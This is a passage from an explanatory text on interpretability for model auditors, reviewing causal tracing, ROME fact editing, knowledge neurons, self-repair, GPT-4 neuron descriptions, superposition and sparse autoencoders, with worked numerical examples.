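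Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. Restoring a single block made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring ones at a time. The best group of MLP blocks, centred on layer 17, recovered 6.6 points, while attention at the same token recovered only 1.6. They also restored the stream while holding the MLP blocks at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the earlier benefit must have depended on what the middle MLP blocks compute. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks recall facts about a subject while processing the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

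"Layer 17" is therefore shorthand for layers 13 to 22, averaged over many facts. Individual facts can differ, and for the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The layer number is also ambiguous, because this paper counts layers from 0 and others count from 1.

Indirect effects can also add up to more than the total effect, so they are not shares of it. In the small network from the last section whose output is min(1, h₁ + h₂), let both neurons be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one returns the output to 1, so each has an indirect effect of 1, even though the total effect is only 1. Yet removing either one alone from the clean run, as before, leaves the output at 1. Causal tracing finds states that are enough to restore an answer when much else is corrupted. To find out whether a state is necessary,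 a researcher has to patch it from the corrupted run into the clean one.

### Rewriting the fact

Meng and colleagues next tried to change a stored fact by editing the model's weights, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The second half of an MLP block multiplies the activations of its hidden neurons, k, by a weight matrix, W, to produce the block's output, v. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is the key for a subject and v is the information stored about that subject.

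To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first average k over several short texts that end in "Space Needle". This gives the key k\*. They then search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, they replace W with:

W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it in the formula keeps the disturbance to other memories as small as possible. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*.

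"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its editing method on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one for 100.0% of the statements and 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. An edit works in one direction only, so changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

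Edits also generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the same location that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the facts are stored there.

### Does the trace find the best layer to edit?

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a single fact predicts where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the fraction of the lost probability that each layer restored, using groups of five MLP blocks. They then applied ROME at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

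The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The average edit scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, for which the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The high scores are also informative in themselves, because an edit at layer 6 changed many facts that traced most strongly to layers 1–3 or 16–20.

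Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this would be surprising because swapping whole layers badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could hold a given fact equally well.

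The credit model shows how this can happen. Patching points to h₃ as the reason for the refusal, because copying its value from the non-resident's run into the resident's raises the resident's score from 2.5 to 3, which is the whole difference between the two applicants. Copying h₂ changes nothing. Yet a developer can remove the difference by raising the outgoing weight of h₂ from 0 to 0.5. The resident's score becomes 4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 3, the same as the non-resident's. This edit changes the weight of a neuron that played no part in the refusal and leaves the penalty in h₃ in place.

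### Are they simply different questions?

Hase and colleagues partly defend causal tracing. They argue that it shows where a representation carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change most affects the answer. If so, a poor match between the two doesn't make the trace wrong.

They tested this reply by making the editing task more like tracing. Erasing or strengthening a fact, instead of replacing it, made little difference. In the closest match, which they call Fact Forcing, they kept the noise on the subject and edited the model to give the correct answer despite it. Tracing results and editing success were then clearly positively related, at least when they edited by fine-tuning, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success. The reply is partly right, because the two methods do address different questions, but even when the questions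 are nearly the same, tracing is a poor guide to editing.

If the reply is right that editing and localization are separate questions, a successful edit can't confirm a claim about location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with truthfulness in the language model Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, and steering 16 random heads in the same way worked much less well. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

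But the steering method relied on the same activations used to choose the heads, so it may have favoured those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each group. The random groups then often did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as tuning the full model. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had ranked highly in the original search. This is one behaviour in one fairly old model, but it is a direct counterexample to the inference that a behaviour is located wherever an edit can change it.

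### The traced layer moves

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) confirms the broad pattern by repeating causal tracing on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject. The best layers to edit overlapped with this region but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo tested layers to choose which to edit.

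The exact layer a trace identifies can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These examples are hand-picked, but if the trace shows where the fact is stored, three wordings of it should not give results up to eight layers apart.

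The layer also depends on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, formulas and descriptions of a rule trace to layers 2–4, while instances of it trace to layers 13–15. Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026), a study of editing methods, reports a shift from layer 8 to layer 14 in a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a layer number found in a base model holds for the product built on it.

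Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, and on average it helps. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found that edits worked better at layers chosen by tracing than at random ones. A gradient-based method that needs less computation beat tracing by 1.94% on an overall score for GPT-2 XL. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the vision-and-language version of Gemma 3, edits succeeded 95.22% of the time at traced layers and 94.77% at the last three layers.

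Datta and colleagues also edited every layer in turn and found that one fixed layer per model usually does nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. This fits both earlier results. Tracing averaged over many facts can point to a part of the network where edits tend to work, while the trace of a single fact adds almost no information about where to edit. But the best fixed layer depends on the test. When the test was whether the edit changed the answer, the best layer ranged from 15 to 19 across five datasets in GPT-2 XL, from 4 to 19 in Llama 2 and from 13 to 35 in Gemma 3. Success rates often differed very little between layers. In Llama 2, on one dataset, edits at three randomly chosen layers produced the new answer with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 96.3% at the layer chosen by the gradient method.

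### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of claim about single neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, they used attribution to find neurons in MLP blocks that express a particular fact when a model fills in a blank. The model expressed the fact less strongly when they suppressed these "knowledge neurons" and more strongly when they amplified them. In two small case studies, they used the neurons to update or erase facts. They warned that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank questions with one-word answers and had hardly explored how the neurons interact.

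Editing facts through the neurons worked much less well. When Meng and colleagues tried the method on CounterFact, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing. This shows that a neuron can affect how strongly a model expresses a fact without giving an editor control over that fact. It doesn't refute the finding about suppression, because the original work used a different kind of model.

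Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to the word "knowledge". They found that the same editing methods can change how a model handles grammar, and they regard the idea that MLP weights store facts as an oversimplification at best. Like "ethnicity neuron", "knowledge neuron" is a description that an auditor needs to test separately.

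*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares several ways of choosing knowledge neurons in a model that handles images and text. Neurons chosen by an earlier method affected the target knowledge less than those chosen by the paper's new method, so which neurons count as knowledge neurons depends partly on the search method.

### When later layers make up the loss

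Ablating a layer does not reliably show whether it stores a fact, because later layers often change their output in a way that offsets the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one, using a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's top-scoring next token. The total effect is how much that score changes after the replacement, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large. When they removed a middle attention layer, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Some later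 attention layers contributed more than before, and some MLP blocks that normally lower the score lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they removed single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the removal. Part of the effect came not from a backup taking over but from a step that rescales the residual stream before the model produces its output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

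Another part of self-repair occurs because later units partly cancel the output of earlier ones. Suppose one unit adds 1 to a score, and a later unit reads that signal and subtracts 0.7. Removing the first unit lowers the score by only 0.3, because the second no longer subtracts anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this cancellation explains most self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely.

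Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the core's signal in steps, labelled λ, from its normal value (+1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to its value for the opposite statement (−1). If a later unit were a backup, it should stay at rest until the signal was lost and then switch on. Instead, most later units followed a straight line:

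Contribution = own part + γλ

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These "counterweights" oppose the core in the intact model and stop doing so when the core's signal disappears. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other units or tasks. In their test, the rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest.

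The same experiment produced one of the strongest results for a single neuron. In Llama 3, swapping the value of one neuron in layer 18 for its value on the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right answer. An auditor could fairly call that neuron important, although 47.3% of the preference remained after the swap.

### "The behaviour sits in layer 17"

Even if a developer has correctly traced an unwanted behaviour to one layer and edited that layer, the trace may not show an auditor that the edit removed the behaviour. Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, "South" (for South Africa) became the leading candidate at layer 42; after it, "Germany" led from layer 24. In this example, the edit seems to have added a new early route to an answer rather than changing what the old route recalled.

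An edited model can also give the new answer but fail on questions that depend on it. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, edits to GPT-2 XL produced the new answer with over 99% accuracy at the best layer. On questions that required one further reasoning step from the new fact, accuracy was at most 48%, whichever layer they edited. GPT-2 XL reasons poorly anyway, but the best result for the much newer Gemma 3 was only 55%. An auditor therefore has to test the edited model with rephrased questions, reversed statements and cases where the behaviour would show up indirectly.

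The trace also doesn't show that other layers can't produce the behaviour. Self-repair can hide their contribution when the developer ablates one layer at a time, and later training can change which layers matter. If the developer offers the successful edit as proof of location, the auditor can ask for the same edit at several randomly chosen layers, with equal effort put into each. If those edits also succeed, the developer has shown that editing layer 17 can change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour comes only from that layer.

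## Automatic descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

Tracing or attribution may show an auditor that a unit matters without showing what it responds to. Researchers used to work this out by reading the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, which takes far too long in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had traced and edited facts. GPT-4 wrote 307,200 descriptions, covering 6,400 neurons in each of the model's 48 layers.

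A typical description, quoted in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), is "this neuron activates for military related words". An auditor could paste that into a report. Each description also comes with a score, but most of the scores are poor, and later tests showed that even good scores guarantee less than they seem to.

### Explain, simulate, score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the method as follows:

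1. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. This is the simulation.
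3. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones s:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

The score depends heavily on the choice of excerpts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain no activation. *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes on the project, explains that OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. There were usually five of each, so half the test consisted of the same kind of text that GPT-4 had used to write the description.

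OpenAI also used a more demanding score, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift when the predicted activations replace the real ones in the running model. The score is 1 if the next-token predictions don't shift at all, and 0 if they shift as much as they do under mean ablation. This takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

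### A score worked out on six tokens

Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to "military words", and the scoring text has six tokens:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| army | 10 | 10 |
| troops | 8 | 10 |
| loan | 3 | 0 |
| debt | 3 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 100 / √(86 × 133.3), or 0.93. Very few neurons in GPT-2 XL have a description that scores this well, yet this description misses two of the four tokens on which the neuron is active. The score is high because the two strong activations dominate the sum. The prediction is 0 on all four other tokens, so it is the same for a loan as for bread.

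A bank's files rarely mention armies, so those weak activations may be almost all of the neuron's activity there. They can still affect the output, because a later layer may multiply them by a large weight. An auditor who searched the descriptions for words about lending would miss this neuron.

A description can also be too broad. Suppose the neuron does not respond to "navy". If "navy" replaced "green" in the table, with a predicted activation of 10 and a real one of 0, the score would drop to 0.53. But the score drops only if the word appears in the scoring text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that at least one of five random excerpts does, so the wrong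 description will usually get a perfect score.

### What the 1.7% counted

Scores fell with depth and averaged 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the project's data. OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the paper, reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8.

The share of "well-explained" neurons that people quote most often, 1.7%, rests on a lower threshold. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, puts at 5,203 the number of neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variance in their activations. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so this threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.71. (Huang and colleagues count about 1.7 thousand neurons at 0.8 or above, which is 0.6% of the total. The similar numbers refer to different groups.)

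The 1.7% is the share of neurons for which one short description by GPT-4 predicted activations fairly well. It doesn't measure how many neurons people can understand, because OpenAI found that humans still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions. The well-explained neurons are also not a random sample of the network. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in early layers, and OpenAI calls most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

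The score also depends on the simulator. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4 writing the descriptions but a version of GPT-3.5 predicting the activations. Random neurons averaged 0.12, and neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 averaged only 0.23. Yet five of the researchers rated GPT-4's descriptions of neurons from this higher-scoring group above 4 out of 5 on average for every version of the prompt. The weaker simulator may explain part of the gap between the low scores and the high ratings. Still, a description can look convincing beside a neuron's recorded activations and predict new ones badly, and an auditor who checks descriptions by reading them, as the raters did, could miss this.

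According to Atkinson and Feucht, description scores fall sharply as the model under study grows. GPT-4's prose descriptions are also worse for later layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports the same decline for neuron graphs, which diagram the token sequences that activate a neuron.

Part of the problem may be the choice to describe single neurons. OpenAI also searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. Their average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The search picked directions for their high scores, so the higher average doesn't show that the model uses them.

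### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases it covers and write a sentence with each, then checked whether those sentences activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covers them. Any activation above zero counted as active.

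Precision was 0.64, so the neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases their descriptions cover. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. Recall was 0.50, so the descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. Among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher original scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

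The recall figure may slightly understate the quality of the descriptions, because GPT-4 wrote them from the strongest examples, while this test counts even the faintest activation. Counting faint activations also makes the precision test easier to pass, yet over a third of the phrases still failed. An auditor should probably worry more about the precision.

Some descriptions are hard to test because they are vague. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing descriptions. An easier remedy in an audit is to have the developer list, before any testing, some inputs that should activate the neuron and some that should not.

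They also tested groups of neurons. For each description, they chose the 16 neurons whose descriptions were most similar to it and fitted a weighted sum of their activations to detect the concept. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 neurons picked at random from a layer. Descriptions hardly help in choosing neurons because so many neurons carry some information about a concept. Finding no neuron described as "ethnicity" is therefore weak evidence that the network has no information about ethnicity, as weak as the failed search for a race feature in Gemma.

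### Other texts and other scores

All of GPT-4's examples came from one body of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021), mentioned at the start, had already shown why this is risky. A neuron's strongest examples within one dataset often seemed to share a single simple concept, but in another dataset the concept was different. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the narrow range of possible English sentences that each common dataset covers, and they recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

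OpenAI similarly warns that its descriptions record a correlation without explaining what produces the activation, so even high-scoring ones could fail on unusual text. An auditor of the credit model would have to collect activations again on real loan applications, because good results on web pages are weak evidence that the descriptions hold there.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scores used to rate such explanations. It either removed many of the correct labels marking which inputs contain a concept or added many wrong ones. A useful score should fall in either case, but many commonly used scores barely changed.

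The six tokens show how that is possible. A score based only on "army" and "troops" gives full marks to both "military words" and "any word at all". Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), make the same criticism of evaluations by paid online raters, which typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations.

OpenAI's simulation score also uses random excerpts, which helps, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, finds that it still favours descriptions that are too broad. For example, if a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" covers every activation but also many cases where the unit does not activate. In their paper's list of contributions, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had already credited Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that descriptions were overly broad.

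Even the recorded activations can be slightly inaccurate. OpenAI's notes on the released data, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, describe a bug from August 2023. The team had run the models with an optimised version of GPT-2's activation function instead of the original. The median error in GPT-2 small was 0.009, so this hardly affects the overall results, but an audit file should still name the software version along with the neuron.

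### What the neuron does to the output

In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description would be the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect with activation patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, copying in its value from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers built such tasks for four kinds of concept (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together account for 27% of the descriptions. For each task, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then patched larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking.

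On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons did somewhat better. A much simpler ranking, which favoured neurons that were highly active on the relevant tokens and not on others, beat both by a wide margin. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. Although the ranking had the advantage of using the test inputs, its success shows that the activations contained information about which neurons matter, and most of that information was lost when GPT-4 put the activations into words.

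OpenAI's announcement had already listed downstream effects among the things the method leaves out, so the result counts more against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit or monitor than against the project itself. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer. But a single neuron's effect depends on the task and the model. Ahmad and colleagues later found one neuron in Llama 3 with a large effect on true-or-false judgements.

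Descriptions of the features found by sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, reviewers rejected 19 of 50 automatic descriptions. Seven missed that the feature was mainly tied to the model's output, and another seven lacked sensitivity, which suggests they were too specific. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces a score for descriptions of what happens when a researcher changes a feature. This score accounts for some features that are missed by methods based on the text that activates a feature.

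### Several descriptions for one neuron

Later work has improved the descriptions in two ways. Transluce, an interpretability start-up, followed the original procedure with better tools. In 2024 it fine-tuned one model to write descriptions and another to simulate activations, and kept the best of several candidate descriptions for each neuron. MAIA, a system for image models that Atkinson and Feucht discuss, generates or edits images to test its hypotheses about a neuron instead of relying on a fixed sample, and uses the results to plan further experiments.

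The other change is to allow a neuron several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o write broad descriptions from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, then split them into single conditions, such as "activates on the plus sign". A clustering program groups similar conditions into "semantic modes". GPT-4o then rewrites each mode's description up to five times, guided by its simulation score.

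They tested this on four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons per layer. The ranges below run across the four layers:

| Model | Average modes per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

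Rewriting helped in every layer tested. But these scores are not comparable with GPT-2 XL's average of 0.15, because the models, the simulator and the selection of neurons all differ, and the method matches each description to one mode instead of the neuron's whole behaviour. The only scored comparison is with the same system without rewriting. Even a score of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

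The number of modes also needs careful interpretation, because the program clusters sentences that GPT-4o wrote, not the activations. In a worked example for neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, GPT-4o first proposed that the neuron activates strongly on "Calculate", "Compute" and similar words. After clustering, all six final descriptions concern programming code, and none includes that idea. If the first proposal was right, even the six descriptions omit something important.

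Liu and colleagues compare some of their descriptions with ones made using Transluce's method. For neuron 12085 in the same layer, the Transluce-style description is the names of specific US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world, in any language or script. The last of these implies that the neuron should respond to "Nairobi", while the Transluce-style description implies that it should not. The comparison has no scores, so an auditor would have to run the model on sentences about Nairobi to find out whether the neuron responds.

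## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over neurons with several meanings

A neuron with three descriptions may do three unrelated things, or it may do one thing that nobody has described well. Much of the argument over which is more common has been about one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. The neuron is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An auditor can study the model directly if most neurons do one thing, but if most mix unrelated concepts, the auditor has to train a second network to separate them and needs reasons to trust that network too.

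### Neuron 4e:55

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described the neuron, number 55 in a layer labelled 4e, in *Zoom In* (2020), an article about finding circuits, small groups of connected units that carry out a task together. They found that it was active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and concluded that these had nothing in common. Images generated to activate it as strongly as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no shape shared by all three. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

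*Zoom In* based its explanation on another part of the network, where one layer contains a neuron that detects cars fairly cleanly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that this neuron connects to many polysemantic neurons in the next layer, including some that look like dog detectors. Olah and colleagues suggested that this arrangement, which they called superposition, saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a pattern across the dog neurons could represent "car" until a later layer recovers it.

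### Three features in two neurons

In this theory, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons, in directions that are nearly perpendicular. It relies on the features being sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Elhage and colleagues studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training networks small enough to inspect completely. Two neurons can store three features, even though at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other in that space.

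Take the features cat, car and boat, with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃. Give each a direction at 120 degrees to the other two: (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for car and (−0.5, −0.87) for boat. The two neurons, which unlike those in the credit model can be negative, then have these values:

a = x₁ − 0.5·x₂ − 0.5·x₃

b = 0.87·x₂ − 0.87·x₃

To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies a and b by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. It then replaces a negative total with zero, a step that engineers call a ReLU:

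- cat = max(0, a)
- car = max(0, −0.5·a + 0.87·b)
- boat = max(0, −0.5·a − 0.87·b)

| Present in the image | a | b | Cat recovered | Car recovered | Boat recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cat on its own subtracts 0.5 from the totals for car and boat, and the ReLU sets both negative totals to zero. When a cat and a car appear together, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's total. Both totals remain positive, so the ReLU does not change them, and each feature comes out at half strength. When a cat, a car and a boat are all present, all three totals are zero.

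The errors are tolerable if the features are rare. If each feature appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, then about 99% of the images that contain any of them contain only one. Elhage and colleagues found that training produces networks that represent more features, with some of these errors, when the features are rare enough. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a plain-language account, describes five concepts packed into two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might be misread as "apple".

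Neuron a is positive for cats and negative for both cars and boats. Someone who named it "the cat neuron" and set it to zero to remove the cat signal would also weaken the car signal, from 1 to 0.75.

### Several meanings without superposition

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, whose directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can recover the two features exactly even when both are present. The network has enough neurons for its features, but individual neurons are the wrong units to examine.

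The network may also represent features non-linearly. For example, an activation near 1 could stand for "cat" and one near 2 for "car", and later neurons could separate the two ranges. Or the network may build a representation from parts that have no meaning of their own. Three on-off neurons can distinguish eight animals, just as three binary digits can distinguish eight numbers. Each neuron is then on for four of the animals, which need not have anything in common.

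According to *Features*, a tutorial on interpretability, neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. A neuron's random starting weights may happen to favour two features slightly, and training can strengthen both.

The cause matters for an audit because rotated features can be recovered exactly, while features in superposition interfere with one another whenever they occur together. A list of the inputs that activate one neuron usually doesn't show which cause applies.

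### A second network to untangle the first

If superposition is common, the units worth studying are directions across many neurons, and researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions from recorded activations. It converts a layer's activations h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from the list:

f = max(0, W₁h + c)

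ĥ = W₂f + d

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, c and d to minimise this loss:

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises explanations that use many features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

An SAE with three dictionary entries, trained on the toy network, could learn the directions for cat, car and boat. But the penalty shrinks its activations slightly. For a cat alone, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the activation for a cat is 0.9 instead of 1.

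A larger dictionary can also learn entries for features that the network doesn't store. It can rebuild the activations for a cat and a car together, (0.5, 0.87), from "cat" and "car" at a penalty of 2λ, or from a single extra entry, "cat with car", at a penalty of λ. If the pair occurs often enough, training favours the extra entry.

Early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and had a person rate how interpretable the neurons and the SAE features were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature got 12. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that in the cat-and-car neuron's network, SAEs found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed and split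 some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

Part of the problem was what the dictionaries left out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the damage from replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale, even though a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 for a good model is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 for a poor one. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher who has trained large SAEs, basically agreed. He proposed testing, in addition to reconstruction, whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active.

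Dictionaries also have no natural size. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. For example, one feature for Base64-encoded text became three, including one mostly for digits and one mostly for letters. The number of features an auditor finds for ethnicity may therefore depend on the size of the dictionary. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

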